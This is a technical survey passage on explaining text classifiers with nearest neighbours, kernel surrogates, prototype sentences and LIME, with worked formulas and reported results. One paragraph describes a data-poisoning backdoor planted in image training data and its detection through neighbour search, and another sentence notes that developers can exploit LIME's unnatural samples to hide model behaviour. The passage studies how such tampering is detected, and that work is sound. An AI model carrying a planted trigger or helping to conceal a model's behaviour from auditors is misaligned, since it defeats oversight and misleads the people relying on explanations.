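The choice of layer matters too. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) tested this on image classifiers by comparing the network's label for each of 1,000 test images with the label of the nearest training image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the two labels matched for 32.8% of images at the first layer they tried and 88.1% at the last. On handwritten digits, agreement rose from 96.2% to 99.8%.

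They concluded that the last layer is the best place to look for neighbours. That is right if the aim is to reproduce labels, but the result follows partly from how a network classifies. Near the end of the network, inputs with the same predicted label have to lie on the same side of a simple boundary, so a neighbour is likely to share an input's label even if the two have little else in common. High label agreement at the last layer therefore doesn't show that the particular neighbours are informative.

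### The Deep k-Nearest Neighbors algorithm

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoid choosing a layer by using all of them. Their algorithm leaves the trained network as it is and changes only how it arrives at a label:

1. Run every training example through the network and save its vector at each layer.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the *k* training examples whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the input's vector.
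3. For each candidate label *j*, count the neighbours at all layers that have some other label.

This count is the *nonconformity* of the label:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{L} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

where *L* is the number of layers and Ω<sub>λ</sub>(*x*) is the collection of labels of the *k* neighbours at layer λ.

To judge whether a count is high, the algorithm compares it with counts for a *calibration set*, labelled examples that took no part in training. The share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high is

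$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

where *A* holds the nonconformity of each calibration example with its true label. The predicted label is the one with the largest *p<sub>j</sub>*. That largest value is the prediction's *credibility*, and 1 minus the second-largest value is its *confidence*.

For example, suppose a network has four layers and *k* is 75, which gives 300 neighbours. If 240 are positive reviews and 60 are negative, the nonconformity is 60 for "positive" and 240 for "negative". If 300 of 750 calibration reviews have a nonconformity of at least 60, and 15 have one of at least 240, then *p* is 0.40 for "positive" and 0.02 for "negative". The label is therefore positive, with a confidence of 0.98 but a credibility of only 0.40. The alternative label is very unlikely, but the training data supports the chosen label less well than it supports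 the labels of most calibration reviews.

Papernot and McDaniel wanted a classifier that could recognise unfamiliar or manipulated inputs. They tested it on three image tasks, where its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. The classifier replaces the network's last step and bases its labels on an input's nearest neighbours. These neighbours explain the original network's labels only as far as the two models agree, and similar accuracy does not establish agreement.

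### Conformity and the importance of words

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, brought the algorithm to text. They used it to measure the importance of words rather than to show people similar texts. Their measure is *conformity*, the share of neighbours whose label is the predicted label *ŷ*. With *k* neighbours at each of *L* layers, this is

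$$c(x) = 1 - \frac{\alpha(x,\hat{y})}{kL}$$

In the example above, the conformity is 240/300, or 80%. The importance of a word is the drop in conformity when one deletes it:

$$\mathrm{importance}(w_i) = c(x) - c(x \text{ without } w_i)$$

This is ordinary ablation except for the quantity recorded. The usual method, which Wallace and colleagues call confidence leave-one-out, records the drop in the network's probability for its predicted label. They argue that this probability is a poor guide because networks can be very confident about meaningless text.

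They tested two kinds of network that predate current language models, on six tasks. They set *k* to 75 and report that other values gave similar results. On sentences from film reviews, the recurrent network was right 86.7% of the time with its normal output and 86.6% with the neighbour vote. On the language-inference dataset SNLI, the figures were 81.2% and 81.0%. These accuracies don't establish fidelity, which is how often the neighbour vote matches the normal output. On the film reviews, with error rates of 13.3% and 13.4%, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0.1% to 26.7% of sentences.

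The conformity method concentrated importance on fewer words than the two methods it was compared with. Wallace and colleagues divided each word's importance by the total for its sentence, then counted the words above a threshold of 0.05. In sentences averaging about 20 words, conformity highlighted an average of 3.65 words, confidence leave-one-out 5.79, and a method based on the network's gradients 5.32. In a favourable remark about a film on cultural differences, both comparison methods highlighted words that Wallace and colleagues regard as irrelevant, such as "fiction" and "clash".

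The lists are shorter partly because conformity changes in steps. The recurrent network had five layers and therefore 375 neighbours, and conformity can change only if at least one of them is replaced by a neighbour with a different label. Deleting "fiction" might lower the network's probability from 0.99 to 0.97 without causing such a replacement. That drop is still a real change in the network's output, even if it is of no use to a reader.

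Their most interesting test used "terribly", which is negative by itself but strengthens the praise in "terribly charismatic". They took positive sentences containing "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. In each of the 66 new sentences, they ranked the words from the most negative influence to the most positive. The two usual methods, gradients and confidence, placed "terribly" at or near the most negative position on average, with mean ranks of 1.1 and 1.68, while its mean rank with conformity was 7.9.

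Wallace and colleagues treat the low ranks as failures to read the word in context. But a rank of 1.68 means that removing "terribly" usually raised the network's confidence in a positive label more than removing almost any other word did. The network itself may be failing to read the word in context. If so, confidence leave-one-out correctly reveals the flaw, and conformity hides it. The test shows that conformity is closer to a human reading, but not that it is more faithful to the network.

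### Artefact words and redundant texts

They also applied the method to the SNLI artefact words that Gururangan and colleagues had identified. For each label, they took validation examples containing one of the top five artefact words and ranked all the words in the hypothesis by importance, with 1 as the most important. The table gives average ranks for some of the fifteen words.

| Word | Label | Rank by conformity | Rank by confidence |
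|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "sleeping" | contradiction | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| "cat" | contradiction | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| "no" | contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| "tall" | neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| "animal" | entailment | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| "outside" | entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |

Conformity ranked fourteen of the fifteen words higher than confidence did, and the two tied on "nobody". These ranks come from a network that read both sentences, so they are better evidence than word counts alone that networks use artefacts. In one example, the premise describes dogs at the edge of the ocean and the hypothesis describes the pets sleeping on the grass. The method assigned nearly all the importance to "sleeping", although the contradiction also depends on "pets", because people could be sleeping on the grass without contradicting the premise.

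We can conclude that conformity is the better method for finding artefacts only if we know that the network relies on these words as heavily as the conformity ranks suggest, which is still in question. One could test this by replacing each word with a suitable alternative and counting how often the network's label changes.

The method fails on redundant texts. If a review expresses praise in four ways, deleting one word leaves the vector close to the same positive neighbours, and no word gets any importance. Confidence leave-one-out often still shows a small change. Wallace and colleagues describe their method as having higher precision but slightly lower recall. Deleting sets of words together, as Martens and Provost did with web pages, would handle many such cases but would require more queries.

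Wallace and colleagues report that they found no neighbours a person could interpret as examples, for either film reviews or SNLI. The 75 neighbours at each layer were useful for measurement but not as explanations by example.

### What BERT's neighbours suggested about colours

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, had more success with BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They used only the last layer, and from it only the vector for a marker that the model places before the text. They rescaled each coordinate to a common spread and gave closer neighbours more weight. For neighbour *i* at squared distance *d<sub>i</sub>*, the weight is

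$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}}$$

The constant *T* controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the three nearest examples are at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, and their labels are contradiction, entailment and entailment. With *T* = 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the prediction is contradiction. With *T* = 5, the weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the prediction is entailment. The same neighbours can support either label depending on *T*, so an explanation that lists them should also give their weights.

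The group looked for artefacts by reading the neighbours of examples that BERT got wrong. They trained BERT on 1,666 SNLI examples. One test premise described a man in a white and orange shirt jumping into the air, and BERT wrongly predicted that it contradicted the hypothesis that his feet were off the ground. The four nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned colours, such as purple and black. This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction. LIME, the local surrogate method, also gave the colour words high weights.

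After training on a larger set that included minimally edited examples with changed labels, BERT got this example right, and the example's nearest neighbours no longer had colours in common. But the new data introduced another artefact. BERT now predicted "contradiction" for a neutral example with "not" in the hypothesis, which it had previously got right, and several of that example's new neighbours were contradictions with "not". BERT's accuracy on entailment examples containing negation fell by 10%.

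Reading neighbours is thus a good way to come up with hypotheses, but it provides only weak evidence for them. SNLI premises are photo captions, which often mention colours anyway, so finding four neighbours that mention colours means little without knowing how many randomly chosen contradictions would do the same. The accuracy figure for negation is stronger evidence because it is based on many examples, compared before and after the change in training data.

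Neighbours can also expose mistakes in the labels. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 examples and flagged those whose label differed from BERT's prediction for a nearby text. They flagged about 145 examples and found about 122 of the 167 wrong labels (precision 0.84, recall 0.73). A search based on BERT's training loss had to go through about 65% of the data to find as many. This check requires the dataset's own labels. Storing the network's predicted labels instead, as for a surrogate, imitates the network better but makes the check impossible.

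### Do the neighbours cause the decision?

When the stored texts are the network's training data, an input's nearest neighbours are not necessarily the examples from which the network learned its answer. To test for a link, Rajani and colleagues ranked training examples by how often they were among the 16 nearest neighbours of others. Removing the top 10% and retraining lowered BERT's performance by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for a random 10%. So these examples mattered more than average for the network as a whole.

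The result does not hold for single decisions. For each of 500 test images, Yadav and Chaudhuri removed only that image's nearest neighbours from the training data, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether its predicted label changed. With handwritten digits, at most 1% of labels changed. With CIFAR-10, between 19% and 24% changed, but removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one.

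The CIFAR-10 figure probably overstates the neighbours' influence. Removing a single image from a training set of tens of thousands changed the label in 21.2% of cases, and the network's loss on the test image usually fell rather than rose. Much of the change may come from retraining, which can produce a different network each time. Retraining on the full training set as a control would settle this, but Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report one. They suggest the remaining training data usually contains enough information to replace the missing neighbours.

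### Prototype sentences for large language models

A long review rarely has a close neighbour in every respect, so *ProtoSurE* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025, *Learning to Explain*) compares single sentences with a small set of *prototypes*, vectors that represent typical kinds of sentence. It is a full surrogate because its training labels are a large language model's predictions.

ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and turns each into a vector with an encoder, a separate, smaller language model. It clusters the sentence vectors from the training texts and uses the cluster centres as the initial prototypes. To calculate a sentence's contribution to a label, it multiplies the sentence's cosine similarity to each prototype by that prototype's weight for the label, then adds up the results. The text's score for the label is the sum of its sentences' contributions.

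In an example from the paper, a sentence about a spotless hotel room has a similarity of 0.92 to a "cleanliness" prototype with a positive weight of 0.95, and multiplying the two gives 0.87. A sentence about helpful staff adds 0.70, and one about breakfast adds 0.45, for a total of 2.02. This explanation is much easier to follow than a list of word weights. But in the breakfast sentence, the guest complains of "only a few cold pastries" before praising the coffee, and the sentence still counts as clearly positive. The prototype seems to reflect the topic of breakfast more than the guest's opinion of it.

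Wei and colleagues fitted the surrogate to four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. It matched the models' labels 89.58% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 98.7% for Mistral-7B on hotel reviews to 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on sorting encyclopaedia entries into people, animals, buildings and natural places. The surrogate also needed few queries. For one model on hotel reviews, agreement was 95.0% with 128 labelled texts and 98.4% with 1,024.

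The paper doesn't compare these figures with a classifier fitted to true labels. For hotel reviews, where a capable language model is probably right nearly all the time, such a classifier might reach almost the same agreement. The surrogate's low agreement with Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopaedia entries may be due to many mistakes by the model that the surrogate could not reproduce, since the task is easy and agreement with the other three models was between 87.0% and 94.7%.

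Ablation gives more direct evidence. When Wei and colleagues deleted the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked most important, the language model changed its label in 18.7% of cases on average. Deleting the sentence chosen by integrated gradients, an attribution method that uses the model's internals, changed the label in 15.8%. The surrogate was somewhat better at finding decisive sentences, but most decisions did not depend on any single sentence.

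The similarities in ProtoSurE come from the encoder, not from shared words or the language model under study. The method does use attributions from inside the language model to decide which words in a sentence count most, but these raised agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. An auditor who can only query the model could therefore leave them out and lose little agreement. The prototypes can move during training, and the reader is shown the training sentence nearest to each prototype's final vector. The closer the sentence is to that vector, the better it represents the prototype.

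### Kernel machines as weighted sums of similarities

A neighbour vote gives a few texts equal weight and ignores the rest. A *kernel machine* instead gives every stored text its own weight and adds up weighted similarities:

$$g(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, \kappa(x, x_i)$$

Here the *kernel* κ measures the similarity of two texts, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the learned weight of stored text *i*, and *N* is the number of stored texts. A stored text with a positive weight moves similar texts towards the positive label, and one with a negative weight moves them away from it.

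The linear SVM described earlier is a kernel machine too. Training produces word weights that are a weighted sum of the training texts, *w* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, and so the score can be written in two ways:

$$g(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j = b + \sum_i a_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* · *x* is the sum of the products of the two texts' word values. The left-hand form explains a decision by its words and the right-hand form by training texts. Most other kernels allow only the explanation by texts, because there is no longer a single weight for each word.

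*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to present such an explanation. A classifier computes the similarity of a question to stored questions called landmarks, and an attribution method finds the landmarks that contributed most. The explanation is then that "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" asks for a location because it resembles "What is the capital of California?". This is convincing partly because the questions are short and nearly identical, whereas two film reviews are seldom so short or so similar.

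### A kernel built from the network's gradients

A kernel used to explain a particular network should reflect which inputs that network treats as similar. It could be the cosine similarity of the network's final-layer vectors, or it could be based on how networks learn.

The *gradient* of a network's output on a text lists how fast the output would change if one adjusted each parameter slightly. Suppose one takes a small training step, of size η, that raises the output on text *x<sub>i</sub>*. The parameters θ then move by η times the gradient for *x<sub>i</sub>*, and the output on another text *x* changes by approximately

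$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_i)$$

If the gradients of a model's output with respect to its weights point in similar directions for two texts, training on one text also changes the output on the other. The dot product of these gradients, called the *neural tangent kernel*, is therefore a natural measure of the texts' similarity. For a linear model with one weight per word, the gradient is the text's list of word values, so the kernel multiplies each shared word's values in the two texts and sums the results.

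Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared several kernels as surrogates. Their main version adds the products for all output labels and scales the result like a cosine:

$$\kappa(x,x') = \frac{\sum_c g_c(x)\cdot g_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert g_c(x)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert g_c(x')\rVert^2}}$$

where *g<sub>c</sub>(x)* is the gradient of the network's score for label *c*. Part of the justification is a theoretical result that a network trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a kernel machine whose kernel adds up such products over all of training. The surrogate uses only the gradients at the end of training, so the equivalence does not guarantee that it will match the network.

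Their one text experiment used BERT-base on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Four fine-tuned copies of the network averaged 83.4% accuracy. The table compares four of the kernels by Kendall's rank correlation between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities for the correct label.

| Kernel | Rank correlation | Accuracy compared with BERT | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
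| Gradients | 0.81 | +0.1 points | 0.67 |
| Gradients, compressed | 0.80 | +0.1 points | 0.61 |
| Vectors from several layers | 0.65 | −0.3 points | 0.86 |
| Vectors from the final layer | 0.52 | −0.1 points | 0.91 |

All four surrogates were about as accurate as BERT, but the gradient kernel was clearly the best by rank correlation. It put about 90% of pairs of sentences in the same order as BERT, compared with 76% for the final-layer kernel.

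The last column gives the number of sentences that the surrogate and BERT both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one of them got wrong. Because there are only two labels, this ratio and the accuracies determine how often the surrogate's labels matched BERT's, which was roughly 98% of the time for the final-layer kernel and 93% for the gradient kernel. The final-layer kernel therefore imitated BERT's labels better, even though its rank correlation was much lower.

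The two measures can disagree because they depend on different sentences. BERT was right about 83% of the time, so it labelled both sentences correctly in about 70% of pairs. Rank correlation mainly measures whether the surrogate reproduces small differences among these correctly labelled sentences, while label agreement depends on which side of the boundary each sentence falls on. Engel and colleagues suggest that final-layer vectors lose most of the differences between examples of the same class, which would explain why the final-layer kernel matches BERT's labels but not its ranking. Which kernel is better depends on whether one wants to explain BERT's labels or its confidence.

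Engel and colleagues fitted the weights to the true labels of the networks' training data, not to the networks' predictions. Strictly speaking, the resulting models are true-label classifiers that use the network's measure of similarity, and they get information about BERT only through the kernel. Their close match to BERT is still informative, since a classifier using word counts has no such connection to BERT. However, fitting the weights to BERT's log-odds on new sentences would give a proper surrogate, and probably a closer one.

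Computing the full gradient kernel for BERT took 1,200 hours on one high-end graphics processor, while the compressed version took 22 minutes. Each gradient has one entry for each of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters. The compressed version multiplies it by a random matrix, which reduces it to 10,240 numbers and roughly preserves the similarities between gradients. Because compression changed the rank correlation so little, the paper recommends it when there are few labels. Both versions require the network's parameters, so neither can be used on commercial models behind an interface.

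### Decisions that rest on thousands of texts

In a kernel machine, training text *i* contributes *a<sub>i</sub>*κ(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*), plus an equal share of the constant, to the score behind a decision. The contributions add up exactly to that score, so one can check how much of it the top examples account for. In every case that Engel and colleagues plotted, the score came from the bulk of the training data, with no small group of examples dominating. They conclude that showing only the top examples is potentially misleading.

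Suppose a surrogate stores 8,000 reviews and gives a new one a score of 3.0. If the top five reviews contribute 0.02 each, they account for about 3% of the score, and removing them would only lower it to 2.9. A reader who sees those five will probably still think the decision depended on them.

However, the kernel partly determines how widely the score spreads over the data. Engel and colleagues attribute the even spread to the cosine scaling in their formula and saw a different distribution without it. In a neighbour vote, whoever sets *k* fixes the number of examples in advance. If *k* is five, the vote always rests on five reviews, even if the network's behaviour reflects thousands.

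A few neighbours can be very informative when a specific part of the training data causes a behaviour. In another experiment, Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled them as a single target class. The trained network then assigned that class to new images with the square. For each test image, they found the five most similar training images and raised an alarm if at least three had been tampered with. With the gradient kernel, this method caught every tampered test image with almost no false alarms. With the final-layer kernel, it caught only about half, and fewer than 2% of its alarms were correct. A similar search might work for a text model in which a planted phrase triggers a label, but this experiment used only images.

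Any list of examples should ideally show what share of the score those examples account for. If the top five reviews account for 60% of the score, they are a fair summary of the basis for the surrogate's decision, but if they account for only 3%, it would be more accurate to describe the larger group, for instance by its most common words.

### Explaining the neighbour vote itself

A faithful surrogate is of little use if nobody can understand it. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that when the data has many features, the neighbours themselves may be too complex for a person to interpret. This adds to Martens and Provost's doubt about lists of similar documents.

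Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, treat nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel SVMs as models that themselves need explaining. They rewrite each as a small neural network with exactly the same decision boundary, then apply an attribution method designed for neural networks. This is an odd step for anyone who chose a simple classifier to avoid explaining a neural network, but the idea is useful for word counts.

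With *k* = 1, the label depends on whether the nearest positive text *u*<sub>+</sub> or the nearest negative text *u*<sub>−</sub> is closer. The difference between the squared distances is a linear function of the new text:

$$\lVert x-u_-\rVert^2 - \lVert x-u_+\rVert^2 = 2\,(u_+-u_-)\cdot\left(x-\frac{u_++u_-}{2}\right)$$

The text is positive if the sum of its terms, one for each word, is above zero. For example, a review might contain "superb", "slow" and "plot". Its nearest positive neighbour contains "superb" and "plot", and its nearest negative neighbour contains "slow", "plot" and "dull".

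| Word | New review | Positive neighbour | Negative neighbour | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| "slow" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "plot" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "dull" | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The total is +1, so the label is positive. "Plot" contributes nothing because it raises the review's similarity to both neighbours equally. "Dull" contributes although the review doesn't contain it. A list of the words that the review shares with its nearest neighbour would have included "plot" and missed "dull". For a larger odd *k*, the same comparison uses a more distant neighbour from each class. With *k* = 5, for example, it compares the third-nearest positive text with the third-nearest negative one.

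Bley and colleagues tested their method on eleven datasets of tables and images by removing features in order of importance and recording when the classifier's decision changed. For neighbour votes, the method did better than two general-purpose attribution methods on nine of the eleven datasets. One of those two methods removes a single feature at a time, which seldom changes a majority vote. Similarly, deleting one word seldom changes the conformity of a redundant review.

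The method assigns contributions to the features used to measure distance. If those features are word counts, the result is a short, readable list of words, but the distances are not those between the network's own representations. If they are coordinates of BERT's final layer, the result is a list of unnamed numbers, and tracing their contributions back to words through all of BERT's layers amounts to explaining BERT directly.

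## Explaining one decision with a local linear model

LIME, the local surrogate method, can explain a decision without any stored texts. It alters the text being explained only by deleting words, so every coefficient of its linear model belongs to a word in that text. The coefficients describe only how deleting words from this one text affects the deep model's output, even though they look like the word weights of a global surrogate.

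### From one review to a list of coefficients

The blog post *LIME* (2016) uses the sentence "I hate this movie". Altered copies include "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate", and one would expect the output to change mainly when "hate" is missing. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the default implementation. For a text with *d* distinct words, it works as follows:

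1. Draw a number *s* from 1 to *d*, with every value equally likely. Choose *s* of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them. Repeat this to get *n* altered texts, 5,000 by default.
2. Query the target model for the probability of the label on each altered text.
3. Give each altered text a weight that falls as it loses more words.
4. Fit a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared coefficients. Each input is 1 if the word is still present and 0 if it is gone.
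5. Report the largest coefficients.

The regression minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-b-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2$$

where *f(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the target model's probability for altered text *i*, *z<sub>ij</sub>* records whether word *j* is present, *β<sub>j</sub>* is the word's coefficient and *b* is a constant. The weight π<sub>i</sub> comes from the cosine distance between the list of *z* values and a list of ones, which stands for the full text. With *s* words missing, that gives

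$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The *bandwidth* ν sets how quickly the weight falls. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because the code multiplies distances by 100.

In the original version, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to *K* words. They use a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients to select the words, then fit the coefficients by ordinary least squares.

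The weight depends on how many words are missing but not on which ones, so deleting "this" lowers it as much as deleting "hate". The neighbourhood is also wide: at the default bandwidth, a text missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, and one missing half still has a weight of 0.50. For a long review, the weighted average proportion of distinct words removed is about 30%.

Each coefficient estimates how much its word adds to the predicted probability. The blog post gives an example from a random forest that sorts newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity. For one message, the forest's probability of atheism was 0.57, and the header words "Host" and "NNTP" had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports that the forest's new probability was close to that. This check takes only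 one query and is worth doing for any explanation that someone intends to rely on.

### What the coefficients settle to

Because the deletions are random, two runs of LIME on the same review give slightly different coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients settle to fixed values as the number of altered texts grows. Those values depend on the model, the text and the bandwidth. The proof assumes that the model's output is bounded, which is true of probabilities. It also leaves out the selection of *K* words and sets the ridge penalty to zero. Ignoring the penalty is reasonable at the default settings, where λ is 1 and the fit uses 5,000 texts for a few dozen words.

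The proof also gives a sufficient number of altered texts, but that number is too large to be useful in practice. For a review with 29 distinct words and the default bandwidth, it exceeds 10<sup>80</sup>. In experiments on restaurant reviews, the coefficients from 100 repeated runs clustered around the predicted values with 5,000 texts per run, but varied wildly with 50. An auditor who pays for each query therefore cannot save money by using only 50 texts.

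Their second result is that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, exactly in the limit and approximately in a finite sample. This follows from least squares, in which each coefficient is a weighted sum of the outputs. One can therefore explain a random forest by averaging the explanations of its trees. The result applies only when the outputs that LIME receives are the ones being added. If a network adds up evidence as log-odds and then converts the total into a probability, one has to give LIME the log-odds for the result to apply.

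*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) applies this theory to a small network with one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the text. Some researchers treat attention weights as explanations. On one example review, all the methods compared gave "questionable" a high importance, but only LIME and one gradient-based method showed that it counted against a positive label. The attention weights ranked "popular" highest. They are never negative, so they cannot show which label a word favours.

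### A linear model and the factor 1.36

A linear model is a useful test because its correct explanation is known. Suppose the target model multiplies each word's TF-IDF value *φ<sub>j</sub>* by a weight *w<sub>j</sub>* and adds the results. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's coefficient is then approximately

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\, w_j\,\varphi_j$$

Apart from the factor, this is the word's contribution to the score as defined earlier for linear surrogates. LIME therefore ranks the words correctly.

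The factor arises because this version of TF-IDF rescales every text to length 1, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. Among altered texts that keep word *j*, the deletions remove on average a third of the squared length. That raises the word's value by a factor of about 1/√(1 − 1/3) = 1.22. Among texts that keep both *j* and some other given word, the deletions remove a quarter, and the factor is 1/√(1 − 1/4) = 1.15. The regression combines the two:

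$$3\times 1.22 - 2\times 1.15 \approx 1.36$$

The derivation needs three assumptions. The bandwidth must be large enough that all altered texts have equal weight. The text must have many distinct words, because the formula ignores terms that shrink in proportion to 1/*d*. No single word may dominate the text's TF-IDF values, since deleting it would change the others by much more than the average. The calculation also replaces the average of a square-root expression with the expression evaluated at the average, which introduces a small error. Without the rescaling to length 1, the model would be linear in word presence and the factor would be exactly 1.

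The prediction matched LIME's output very well on a review with 29 distinct words, even at the default bandwidth. At a bandwidth of 0.05, the prediction overestimated the size of the coefficients.

### The word "came"

For one restaurant review, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. At the default of 0.25, a reader would conclude that the word raised the model's output.

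Changing the bandwidth changes how much each altered text counts in the fit. At 0.1, a text missing half its words has a weight of about 0.01 instead of 0.50, so the fit depends on nearly complete reviews. The sign for "came" probably changes because the word lowers the output when most of the review is intact and raises it when little is left. Both signs would then be correct, but for different sets of texts.

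Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Some explanations are less sensitive to it. For a small decision tree, the words ranked in the same order at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35. The linear model can be refitted at several bandwidths without new queries, because only the sample weights change. A word whose coefficient changes sign between bandwidths should not appear in an explanation without a warning.

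### Two words that matter only together

Suppose a review contains "not" and "bad", and a model outputs 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. For a long text and a very large bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for a coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_j \approx 6\,\mathbb{E}[z_j f] - \frac{6}{d}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[z_k f]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over altered texts. The share of words that survive is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so an altered text contains two given words with probability 1/3 and three given words with probability 1/4. For either of the two words, the first average is therefore 1/3. In the sum, nearly every *k* is some third word, and the average is 1/4. This gives

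$$\beta_{\text{not}} = \beta_{\text{bad}} = 6\left(\frac13-\frac14\right) = 0.5$$

All other words have coefficients close to zero.

A second model adds 0.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad", regardless of the other word. It is linear in word presence, so LIME recovers 0.5 for each word. A third model, which outputs 1 if at least one of the words is present, also gets 0.5 for each. Its output is the sum of the two words' presence indicators minus the first model's output, so by additivity each coefficient is 1 − 0.5.

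| Model's rule | Coefficient of each word | Constant | *R*² | Output after deleting one of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | 0.5 | −0.17 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either word is enough | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 1 |

All three rules give the same list of word coefficients. If the output is the probability of a positive label, a reader of that list would conclude that "bad" adds 0.5 to the probability, although under the first rule the word has no effect by itself.

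Ribeiro and colleagues note that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when the model is highly non-linear even near the text, and they suggest reporting an estimate of how well the explanation fits. Here *R*² would show that the first and third rules are not linear, but it could not distinguish between them. Their linear fits differ only in the constant, which explanations seldom show. Deleting one word from the intact review distinguishes all three rules.

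The two cases give exactly equal weights only in the limit. At the default bandwidth, the same formulas give each word a weight of about 0.63 when both words are needed and 0.37 when either is enough. This difference is little help with a real network, because its outputs are not exact zeros and ones, so the reader does not know what values to compare the weights with.

### Texts that nobody would write

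LIME fits its coefficients to the network's outputs on thousands of fragments such as "I this movie". Reviewers don't write like this, so the training data probably contained few such fragments, and the network's outputs on them may not reflect how it handles ordinary reviews. A dishonest developer can even exploit the difference between these fragments and ordinary reviews to hide what a model does.

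*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) adds that LIME can generate very few distinct samples from a very short text. A two-word review has only three altered versions, including the empty one, however many times LIME samples them. An earlier paper, *XPROAX* (Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, 2021), gives an example. A network classified "great food" as positive and "horrible food" as negative, both with near certainty. LIME gave "great" a coefficient of 0.70 but "horrible" only 0.04.

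XPROAX, the 2021 paper's own method, replaces the fragments with texts generated by an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into 128 numbers and can turn such numbers back into text. XPROAX first finds real reviews close to the one being explained but with the opposite predicted label. It then moves in small steps between pairs of these reviews, and from the resulting points towards the original review, decoding a new text at each step. After several rounds, it keeps the closest texts with each label and fits a weighted linear regression to their words.

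These neighbours contain words that are not in the original review, and those words get coefficients too. In the 2023 paper, an explanation of "the desserts were very bland" listed "sausage" as an influential word. One neighbour called the sausage "very good", but the network had labelled it negative. "Sausage" occurred fewer than 20 times in the network's 20,000 training reviews, and more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. That looks like a dataset artefact, and LIME could not have found it from this review. However, "sausage" cannot have caused the decision about the desserts, so the finding describes how the network behaves on neighbouring reviews, not why it made that decision.

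*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2024) tests a version without a generator, called XPROB. XPROB starts from real reviews with the opposite label and inserts words from the original review where they are most likely given the adjacent words, based on counts in 20,000 other reviews. The table gives average results for BERT on short restaurant reviews.

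| | LIME | XPROAX | XPROB |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*² of the surrogate | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Drop in BERT's confidence | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per explanation | 0.15 | 8.87 | 1.02 |

To measure the drop in BERT's confidence, they removed the words that an explanation listed as supporting the label, inserted the words listed as opposing it, and queried BERT again.

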